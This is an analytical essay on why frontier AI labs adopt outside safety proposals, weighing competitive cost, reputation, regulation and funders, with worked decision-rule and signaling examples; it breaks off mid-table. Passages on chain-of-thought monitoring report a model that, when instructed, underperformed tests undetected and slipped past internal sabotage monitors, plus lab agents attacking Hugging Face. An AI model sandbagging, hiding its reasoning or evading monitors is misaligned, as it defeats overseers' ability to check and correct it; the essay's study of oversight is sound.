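# Why AI labs adopt safety ideas from outside: cost, reputation, regulation and shared funders

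## What counts as an outside idea and what counts as adopting it

Frontier AI developers, or labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs have adopted several safety practices that outsiders proposed first. They let outside testers probe some of their models, they publish documents describing the models they release, and most have written policies on what they will do if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. They have not adopted other proposals, and the clearest case is a general moratorium on building more powerful systems. Why labs accept some ideas and refuse others matters to people who work on AI safety outside the labs, because they mostly affect models through the companies that build them or the governments that regulate those companies.

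Four features of a proposal might predict whether labs adopt it. Labs may adopt it more readily if they give up little money, time, secrecy or freedom to act relative to their rivals. They may adopt it if doing so raises their standing with the public, customers, staff, investors or officials. It may help a lab prepare for regulation, influence the rules, or persuade legislators that they need not pass any. And it may spread more easily when its proposers and the lab's staff have had the same funders, such as Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. A second question is whether a practice adopted for reasons like these becomes hollow, keeping its name and visible form but no longer serving its proposers' purpose.

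### The main bodies and documents

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers might lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and announced its new name and its move to separate non-profit status in December 2023. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it relies on substantial free model access from them. Apollo Research, a London organisation, tests models for deceptive behaviour, including whether a model will work covertly against the people who run it. The British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, also tests models.

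The first joint promises date from July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as "an important bridge to government action". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Four more companies had signed by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

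Two later documents have a legal basis. SB 53, a California statute that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before; an analysis for the California Assembly called the new bill "much narrower" and its approach "very light-touch". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models (2025), which companies can choose to sign, sets out steps they can take to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

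### Frontier developers and outside ideas

Definitions of the frontier differ. California's statute, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> elementary computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The companies that signed at Seoul instead defined a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The signatories included IBM, Samsung Electronics and the Korean internet company Naver, so a signature at Seoul is weak evidence that a company trains models at the frontier.

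A safety practice counts as an outside idea if people the lab did not employ did most of the work of developing and proposing it before the lab adopted it. The same practice can therefore be an inside idea at one company and an outside idea at another, as model cards are.

A model card is a short document that accompanies an AI model and describes its intended uses, test results and limits. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed cards of one or two pages with results broken down by groups such as race, sex and age. Eight of the nine authors listed Google addresses, and the ninth, Deborah Raji, listed the University of Toronto. The model card is therefore mostly an inside idea for Google but an outside one for OpenAI or Anthropic. Even so, the paper drew on work from outside Google. It cited the electronics industry's datasheets as a precedent, and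 also the work of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student who had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her own face.

Frontier safety policies, in which a lab names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, have a more complicated origin. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals (now METR) with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that inspired the policy. In the policy itself, it thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration", and also named Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, and government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. METR's general description of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), followed on 26 September and already cited a blog post by Anthropic, so the adopter published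 before the proposer. METR wrote that it had been "consulting with several parties", and credited Christiano with much of the content and design. It did not say there what any lab had asked for.

In such cases, a workable rule is to identify the people who did most of the work of formulating the practice before the lab took it up, and to check who employed them at the time. Earlier jobs do not count, such as Christiano's at OpenAI. It also does not matter whether the proposers consulted the lab or the lab later adapted the idea. If the lab's own staff wrote a substantial part of the original proposal, the origin is mixed, and the case can support a conclusion about outside ideas but should not be the only evidence for it.

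By this rule the scaling policy was an outside idea for Anthropic. The evidence is METR's and Anthropic's own accounts, which agree. Each had something to gain, because the credit raises METR's standing and an independent origin makes a company's policy more credible.

METR's idea also came from outside the labs that followed, but they gave up less by adopting it because a rival already had. METR counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025. Treating those as twelve independent acceptances of METR's idea would overstate the evidence.

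Consultation also complicates any test of the four features. METR designed scaling policies as a first step that safety-minded labs could take by themselves, and meant them to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. Anyone who designs a proposal for labs to accept will tend to leave out whatever the labs would certainly refuse. Nearly every adopted idea could then be low-cost because its proposers made it so before any lab made a choice.

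### Five grades of uptake

Uptake is a lab's adoption of a practice. It comes in degrees, and a good deal of confusion about whether labs "listen" to outsiders comes from failing to distinguish them.

- Endorsement: the lab declares the practice a good thing and promises nothing definite.
- Pledge: the lab promises to do it, usually alongside other companies and with no penalty for default.
- Published policy: the lab writes the practice into a standing document of its own, to which outsiders can hold it.
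- Working practice: the lab's staff actually do it, more than once, and there is evidence that they do.
- Practice that changes decisions: the results lead the lab to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a release, restricting a model or adding a safeguard.

Testing by an outside body before a model's release illustrates all of them. The Seoul commitments are an example of endorsement. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, companies agreed that their risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models. Neither clause obliges a company to let outsiders evaluate its models. The signatories also affirm a commitment to external red-teaming, in which testers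 attack a model to find its flaws, but they set no time for it, so the text offers little more than approval of testing before release.

The 2023 White House commitments contain a true pledge to test the security of AI systems internally and externally before release, with independent experts doing part of the testing (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). But companies can make a pledge without promptly acting on it. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

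At the grade of published policy, METR found accountability provisions in all twelve of the frontier safety policies it compared in December 2025. These provisions state an intention to arrange oversight inside and outside the company, which is a weaker commitment than a rule that testers must see each model before launch. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part for each new frontier model. It sets no minimum for outside involvement. Because large developers within California's reach can no longer decline to publish a framework, having one is weaker evidence of willing adoption than it was in 2023.

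METR's list of its own evaluations provides evidence of working practice. From March 2023 to September 2026, it has fifteen entries for tests of particular models or groups of models. METR marks twelve of them as partnerships with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, are labelled "no company involvement". Those three do not count as uptake at any grade, because METR could run them without the developers' agreement. Google and Meta did take part in the Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment described in METR's *Why donate?*, but it covered the AI agents that companies use internally, not a model awaiting release.

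The list also shows that the grades need not come in order. METR, then called ARC Evals, published its work on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, four months before any company made the White House pledge. An entry on the list proves that the lab cooperated with an outside tester, but not that the tester had finished, or had told the lab anything useful, by the day of release. For example, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) reported that the UK institute had tested Claude 3.5 before deployment and that Anthropic had let METR make an "initial exploration" of the model's capacity for autonomous action. But METR's report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out at the end of October 2024, months after the launch. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to be providing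 meaningful oversight.

It is much harder to establish whether outside testing has changed decisions. METR's list gives the model, the date and the company's involvement, but does not link any finding to a delayed or altered launch. Suppose a tester reports a week before launch that a model gives real help to a novice trying to build a weapon. If the lab launches on schedule and prints the finding in the model card, outside testing is part of its working practice. If it postpones the launch until it has fixed the problem, the testing has changed a decision. Anthropic drew much the same line in its 2023 announcement, which promised not to deploy a model of its next risk class if expert red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". The promise is a published policy, but it does not show that a decision changed.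 Labs may also alter their plans in private after an outsider's warning, so a thin public record does not settle the question. The same difficulty applies to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's.

### Predicting uptake and causing it

A feature of a proposal predicts uptake if knowing about it helps an observer guess whether labs will adopt the proposal. A motive causes uptake if the lab would not have adopted the practice without it. Writers on AI policy easily mistake prediction for causation, as in "labs only accept what is cheap".

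Anthropic's 2023 policy announcement shows why a lab's motives can't be inferred from the benefits of adopting an idea. The company assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude, its model, or disrupt their access. It hoped the document would give "useful inspiration to policymakers" and that wide adoption would start a "race to the top" among labs. The policy therefore offered little immediate disruption, usefulness to regulators and a reputation for leadership, but the reason Anthropic gave was to manage the risks of increasingly capable models. A reader of the announcement cannot tell whether those benefits influenced the people who decided or only the stated reason did. The lack of disruption doesn't settle the question, because staff who would have accepted a much more disruptive policy would also accept this one.

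The White House pledges raise the same problem. A year after the pledges, MIT Technology Review asked the signatories what they had done, and most could point to more red-teaming. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who reviewed the replies for the magazine, thought it was unclear whether the companies would have taken these measures anyway. If they would have, the pledges did not cause the measures, even though signing predicted them well.

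The order of events does not settle motive either. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and they made it compulsory. The labs may have shaped the law in advance so that it would require what they already did. Equally, the legislature may have copied a sensible practice from the firms that had tried it. The outcome is also roughly what METR had hoped for in 2023, when it presented voluntary policies as a testbed for later regulation and insisted that they were no substitute for it.

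Better evidence comes from cases where a possible reason for a practice changes but the lab could still continue it. If a lab drops a practice after the threat of legislation recedes, it had probably kept the practice because it expected regulation. If a lab keeps a practice that has become expensive, low cost was not its only reason for adopting it. Internal documents and testimony from former staff can also help, though little of either becomes public. A lab's own explanation is worth recording, mainly as evidence of what it wanted others to believe about its reasons, which may differ from what its executives believed.

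## Competitive cost

The first of the four features is competitive cost. A practice that takes little money may burden a lab in other ways, and its competitive cost can change after the lab adopts it, so the seemingly obvious claim that labs adopt cheap ideas and refuse expensive ones needs testing.

### Five kinds of cost

Some safety practices use money and computing power. OpenAI runs automated monitors over much of its models' work, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. (Inference is running a model, as opposed to training it.) The overhead is therefore a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing. The company added that it varied substantially between workloads.

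A safety practice can also delay a release. A model earns no customer revenue until it launches, and a rival that launches first may win customers who don't come back. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. By November it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI conceded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

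An outside tester who reads a lab's code or talks to its engineers learns things that a competitor would like to know. AI companies fear that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

A safety promise may restrict a lab later, even if it has almost no effect at first because the condition that triggers it seems far off. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It began monitoring every use of Astra with tools and kept a significant number of research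 workloads on hold until they met a new security standard. A lab can take a promise back, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its commitment to pause, but doing so risks its reputation.

Safety practices also take up staff attention. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, pointed out that a lab hardly has to change its routine if it only submits its models to a government tester. A continuing dialogue between the lab and the testers would make the assessment more thorough, but it would take more time and resources on both sides. OpenAI's monitoring also requires its researchers' attention. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

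### Absolute and relative cost

A safety practice has an absolute cost, which is all the money and time a lab spends on it, and a relative cost, which is the advantage it gives rivals that don't adopt it. Suppose a lab spends two weeks on outside testing before every launch. If it does so alone, its rivals gain two weeks to sell a comparable product. If every lab does the same, all the launches move back two weeks and their order doesn't change. Each lab still pays its testers and waits longer for revenue, but none loses customers to a less careful competitor.

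A practice that binds all labs can do little competitive harm to each of them, even if adopting it alone would have ruined any one of them. This gives a lab a reason to support a law that requires something it has declined to do voluntarily.

A shared rule reduces the competitive disadvantage of a safety practice only if each lab believes the others will comply, which is hard to believe when the practice concerns training that outsiders can't see. The rule must also cover the rivals that matter, including those in other countries. Even an equal rule may burden labs unequally, since a 20 percent overhead hurts a company that is short of chips more than one with computing power to spare. If a practice begins at a capability threshold, the leading lab reaches it first and bears the burden first, while its followers use the time to catch up.

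### A decision rule

These costs can be set against the gains in a simple rule. A lab adopts a practice when

R + G + S > D + L

where R is the reputational gain, G the gain in dealing with regulation, and S the benefit of the practice to the lab's own safety. D is the direct cost, meaning whatever the lab would pay even if every rival adopted the practice too. L is the relative loss, the further cost it bears because rivals do not. Any of the five kinds of cost can contribute to both D and L. A delay, for example, postpones revenue (D) and may send customers elsewhere (L).

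S covers only the safety that the lab's leaders value. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that the leaders care about those people or expect to be held responsible for the harm. Shared funders have no separate term because any influence they have would work through how a lab's staff estimate the other terms.

The numbers below are invented and the units arbitrary.

| Practice | R | G | S | D | L | Gains minus costs |
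|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of a test the lab already runs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +3 |
| Give up a more efficient model design that is harder to monitor, while rivals use it | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 15 | −8 |
| Give up the same design when every rival must do so too | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | +1 |

The lab publishes its test results because the gains of 5 exceed the costs of 2. It won't give up the efficient design while its rivals keep it, because the gains of 12 are less than the costs of 20, most of which is business lost to those rivals. If a law bans the design for every lab, that loss disappears. The reputational gain also disappears, because no lab earns credit for doing what all must do, and so does the regulatory gain, because the law already exists. That leaves a safety benefit of 6 and a direct cost of 5, so the lab is slightly better off under the law than without it.

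Outsiders can observe few of these quantities, so a writer can use the rule to explain any decision afterwards by assuming a large enough gain or loss. The rule is informative when someone can estimate the costs before the lab decides, or when only one quantity changes.

### Time and access for outside testers

Testing by outsiders before release can involve all five kinds of cost, so it is a good test of the claim that labs adopt low-cost safety ideas. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models with the US government's AI Safety Institute before and after release. Haven, who had worked on governance strategy for a technology company, noted that the full agreement was not public and that the press release mentioned no consequence for a lab that disregarded the results. Testing in that form did little to limit the labs' freedom to act.

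Low cost does not explain everything about the labs' behaviour, since they responded differently to similar requests from the British institute. They had made it a comparable promise in 2023. Haven reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through by June 2024, whereas OpenAI had shared models after launch and it was uncertain whether it had given access beforehand. Anthropic followed through even though its co-founder Jack Clark had told Politico in April 2024 that testing before deployment was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

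The length of the testing window would provide a sharper test. If competition limits testing, labs should give testers less time when rivals are about to launch and more when rivals are also waiting. Checking this would require the number of days each tester had with each model, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026. An evaluation's publication date does not supply that number, since a report can appear months after the launch, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions external testing for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) but not how long the testers had.

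Durations have been reported for a different arrangement, in which evaluators work inside the company. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, each placed one researcher with OpenAI for 22 days, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and The Straits Times reported that they used OpenAI devices, which never left the premises. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research is to have six people inside the company for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

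These periods can't be compared with the time a tester gets before a launch, because the summer pilot examined OpenAI's monitoring system and the November assessments focus on training and internal use. An assessor who is already present during training need not hold up a release. The lab therefore loses less time but exposes more secrets, though it can limit that exposure through the terms of access, which evaluators have disputed. So by 2026 at least one lab had accepted outside scrutiny that exposed more of its secrets than what it had agreed to in 2024. The claim that labs adopt what burdens them least fits the loose agreements of 2024 better than the later arrangements.

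### Keeping written reasoning readable

Current reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. A person or another AI system can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that the model intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues urged developers to take care to preserve this opportunity. The two lead authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, so the proposal came from both inside and outside the AI companies.

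The argument for the proposal starts from how the Transformer, the usual design of language model, works. A Transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces. A long sequence of dependent steps won't fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, using the text as working memory. On hard enough problems, some of the reasoning must therefore pass through the text. The text is usually understandable because models first learn to write from human language. A monitor may still miss things, because a model may write only the innocent part of its reasoning or do something harmful that needs little reasoning.

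Korbak and colleagues described several ways in which developers could lose the benefit of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Heavy reinforcement learning may make the text drift away from ordinary English. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. New designs may let a model reason at length without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommended that developers devise tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents released with new models), and consider them when deciding what to train and deploy.

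Little of this required much effort in 2025. The leading models reasoned in readable language by default, so a lab mostly had to measure a property its models already had and avoid damaging it. Measurement soon became easier too. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provided a prompt that any capable language model could use to score two aspects of monitorability: whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer.

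OpenAI adopted the inexpensive parts. It built monitorability tests, added the results to the system cards of several existing models, and released data and code so that other developers could report the same measure. In March 2026 it began reporting how well a model can deliberately control what it writes in its chain of thought. Low scores are reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning will have difficulty disguising it. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts at a length of 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

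Protecting the reasoning during training took more vigilance. In reinforcement learning, developers often use automated graders, AI models that read a transcript and give it a score that feeds into the reward. If the grader sees the chain of thought, the model may learn to make its reasoning look good. OpenAI discovered that some graders had seen the chain of thought by mistake, and published *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* confirmed that graders had access to the reasoning in some training of recent models. It mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which offered evidence that the reasoning had not become harder to monitor. Hiding text from a grader takes little computing power, but staff have to check that it stays hidden in every training environment.

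At the end of September 2026, OpenAI recommended the precaution to the industry. Its guidelines for reinforcement learning advise against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI called the guidelines initial and was still working on a framework to codify them.

By then OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed the change on 3 September, and the system card, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, called it a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform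 on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI described preserving monitorability as a "core goal" of its research. It also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, and that it had found no sign that Astra was encoding hidden reasoning in innocent text.

It is unclear whether OpenAI stopped keeping its reasoning readable because doing so had become expensive. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, a more efficient design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more reasoning between written words. Korbak and colleagues had warned about designs of this kind. But the experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were alarmed mainly about the precedent, and did not necessarily think that the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor. The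 fall in monitorability could have other causes. OpenAI may also have judged that better behaviour outweighed some loss of visibility. The 2025 proposal explicitly allowed this trade, including the possibility that a lab might adopt a less monitorable design and document the decision in the system card.

The case supports a limited form of the cost claim. OpenAI adopted testing and publication, which were cheap, and the test results did not stop it from releasing Astra. The decision rule would predict this pattern if efficiency was at stake, but OpenAI's actual reasons remain unknown.

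The relative part of the cost is easier to see. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. He urged Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Such a standard would address the relative loss, as in the third row of the table, but not the direct cost of forgoing an efficient design.

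### Labs can change what a practice costs

A sceptic may object that cost explains little, because a lab that wants a practice can redesign it to cost less. In OpenAI's monitoring, for example, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful and expensive automated investigators. Because the expensive systems run only on suspicious cases, OpenAI can monitor far more activity than if it used them on everything. Haven suggested something similar for government testing, a common secure interface through which several labs could serve several countries' institutes. Each connection after the first should take less work.

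Labs can also choose between a smaller model that reasons for longer and a larger one run at low reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that the smaller model can match the larger one's ability and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power. The company called this extra expense a "monitorability tax". The size of the tax depends on which models the lab has built. A lab may also make its own earlier commitments more expensive to keep by investing in a design that makes readable reasoning less efficient.

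The objection is right that cost and willingness affect each other. If observers measure cost only after adoption, they will find that adopted practices are low-cost, partly because the adopters worked to make them so. A fair test uses the cost when the practice was proposed, before a lab invested in lowering it, and also considers how the lab lowered it. Staged monitoring saves computing power but still covers every token, so it keeps most of its purpose. Asking testers only to receive a model and send back a report saves staff time but gives up some of the assessment, and with it much of the purpose.

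Redesign has limits, however. OpenAI reported that even its staged system had an overhead of about a fifth of the compute it monitored. A better interface also can't remove the delay when a lab decides that a model is not yet safe to release.

### Expensive safeguards that a lab adopted

OpenAI's response to a security incident in 2026 is the clearest counterexample to the claim that labs accept only practices that demand little of them. In July, its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each workload before allowing it to resume. It isolated risky work more strictly and required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. On 18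 August, when OpenAI described these measures, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It said the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, it extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra that involved tools, at what it called significant compute cost.

This fits the decision rule, which compares costs with gains. Before July, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and largest training runs but not every workload that used tools. It could have paid for the wider coverage earlier, but in July it had new evidence of the harm its models could do, including to the company itself. That suggests the motive was S, the lab's own safety benefit, though the attack must also have made it more valuable to reassure customers and officials. All three gains probably rose together, so the episode can't show which of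 them led OpenAI to widen its monitoring.

It is also imperfect evidence about outside ideas, because isolated computing environments and restricted network access are ordinary security engineering. Safety cases are closer to an outside idea. They are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power used them before AI companies took an interest. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it treated full safety cases as an aspiration. By November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, in the same post where it admitted to slower releases.

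All these figures and descriptions come from OpenAI, which had reason after the attack to emphasise how much it was giving up. The costs were real but limited. The pause on deployment-focused training lasted two weeks, and OpenAI released Astra sixteen days after announcing it. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra looks more expensive, because a finished model that customers can't buy earns nothing while rivals keep selling theirs.

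## Reputational gain

The decision rule uses a single number, R, for reputational gain, but a lab has several audiences, who see different parts of its conduct and do not all reward the same things. R also changes as rivals adopt the same practice.

### Legitimacy

Sociologists usually call an organisation's standing its legitimacy. Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) defines this as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable or proper by the norms and beliefs of the society around it. A lab can therefore have legitimacy among people who know little about its conduct, and can gain it by doing what people expect of a responsible company, whether or not that makes a model safer.

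Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when an audience approves of it because they benefit from it, moral legitimacy when they approve because they think it acts rightly, and cognitive legitimacy when they take its way of working for granted. A bank that picks a model because the developer's safety documents satisfy the bank's lawyers grants the developer pragmatic legitimacy. Frontier safety policies may be acquiring cognitive legitimacy, since people now notice when a large developer doesn't have one.

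*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) gives three reasons why organisations in the same field grow alike even when this doesn't make them more efficient. Governments and other powerful bodies press them to conform, they copy one another when they are unsure what works, and professionals carry the same standards from one employer to the next. All three operate among AI labs. California requires safety frameworks from the largest developers. Nobody yet knows which practices would prevent a catastrophe, so it is reasonable for labs to copy one another. They can do so quickly, as when Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. Safety researchers also move between labs and non-profits.

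DiMaggio and Powell added that early adopters of a practice often want to perform better, but that once the practice has spread far enough, adopting it brings legitimacy more than results. If so, Anthropic's reasons for writing a scaling policy in 2023 are weak evidence of why the twelfth company published one. The first adopter may want to stand out, while the twelfth may only want to avoid looking worse than the others.

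### What each audience can see

**The public** can read pledges, safety policies and system cards, but most people rely on journalists and scorecards. They notice harm more easily than precaution. By mid-2026 OpenAI and Google faced a growing number of wrongful-death suits over their chatbots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The public doesn't see the accidents that a monitoring system prevents.

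**Customers** see how the product behaves, including which requests it refuses, and when a new model arrives. Individual users therefore notice some drawbacks of safety measures, such as blocked requests, more readily than the benefits. Business customers can ask for security documents and negotiate terms before they buy.

**Staff** are the only audience who can see whether the lab runs its tests properly and whether managers overrule the results, but even they may know less than outsiders assume. The AI Whistleblower Initiative is a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns. Its *AI Companies* found that a large share of the current and former insiders interviewed did not know of, or did not understand, their employer's system for reporting problems. Recruits see what the public sees, plus whatever friends at the lab tell them.

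**Investors** with large stakes can ask for confidential documents, and some sit on boards. Smaller shareholders depend on published material.

Officials can test models through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and demand documents where a law allows it. They are also customers, and may want something quite different from what safety advocates want, so a decision that raises a lab's standing with one group can lower it with the other. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Experts who graded the company for the Future of Life Institute credited its limits on such uses but still criticised its military work.

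A lab that wants public credit has reason to prefer practices that produce a document. That may help explain why many more companies have published safety policies than have worked with METR on evaluations. But cost could also explain the difference, since writing a document is usually cheaper than working with a tester.

### Costly signals

Outsiders who can't observe how careful a lab is have to infer it from something they can observe. *Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, explains when such an inference is sound. In Spence's model, employers can't tell able workers from less able ones before hiring them. If education is easier for able workers, they may be the only ones who find a degree worth getting. Employers can then treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if it taught the worker nothing useful.

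The same reasoning applies to labs, again with invented numbers. Suppose any lab that adopts a practice gets a reputational gain worth 10 units. Adoption costs a careful lab 4, because that lab already runs the tests and keeps the records. It costs a careless lab 12, because that lab would have to build the tests or reveal that it had none. The careful lab gains 6 by adopting and the careless lab would lose 2, so only the careful lab adopts, and anyone who sees the practice can conclude that the lab is careful.

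Now suppose the practice costs either lab 3. Each gains 7, both adopt, and adoption tells an outsider nothing.

The reputational reward for adopting will shrink if outsiders realize that careless labs adopt too. Suppose adopting costs 3, half of all labs are careful, and outsiders value a lab they know to be careful at 10 and one they know to be careless at 0. When every lab adopts, outsiders can only value each one at the average, 5. Adopting is still worthwhile, since 5 is more than 3 and a lab that refused would look careless. So every lab keeps paying 3 without standing out from the others.

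The signal works only while the reward lies between the two costs, so too large a reward makes it fail. In the first case, if the reward rose from 10 to 15, the careless lab would gain 3 by adopting, so it would adopt too. Public enthusiasm for a practice can therefore make its adoption less informative.

A safety practice that is easy for every lab to adopt spreads readily, and the credit for it fades as it spreads. The credit lasts when a practice is easy only for careful labs. For example, a lab that expects good results risks little by letting outside testers publish whatever they find, while a lab that expects bad results risks a great deal. People who design safety proposals might do better to look for practices that are easier for careful labs than for careless ones, rather than practices that are easy for all.

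Spence's argument assumes that the audience knows roughly what a practice costs each lab. Few members of the public know this about AI safety practices, so a lab may keep earning credit for a cheap one for years. Staff and specialist researchers are likely to realize sooner that it is cheap.

### Two public scorecards

Scorecards might help by sparing the public the work of checking developers itself. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release. The average rose from 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, to 58 in May 2024, partly because developers gave the researchers information they had not published before. It fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, according to Stanford University (2025), with Meta dropping from 60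 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-last in 2025.

The researchers updated their criteria for 2025, which partly explains the fall in the average and may also have changed the ranking. Still, these results contain no evidence that scoring made the best-known labs more open. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78, while a middle group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36. Business customers may reward disclosure, or the first three companies may have fewer secrets that rivals want.

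The AI Safety Index covers safety practices more broadly. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to governance. They used public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies, each expert taking the domains they knew. They judged against absolute standards and chose their own weights for the indicators. The Institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

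The Institute's own team also rated the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10, using public documents and survey answers.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Whistleblowing policy public by June 2026 | Quality of that policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes, for breaches of its scaling policy | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | 5.4 |
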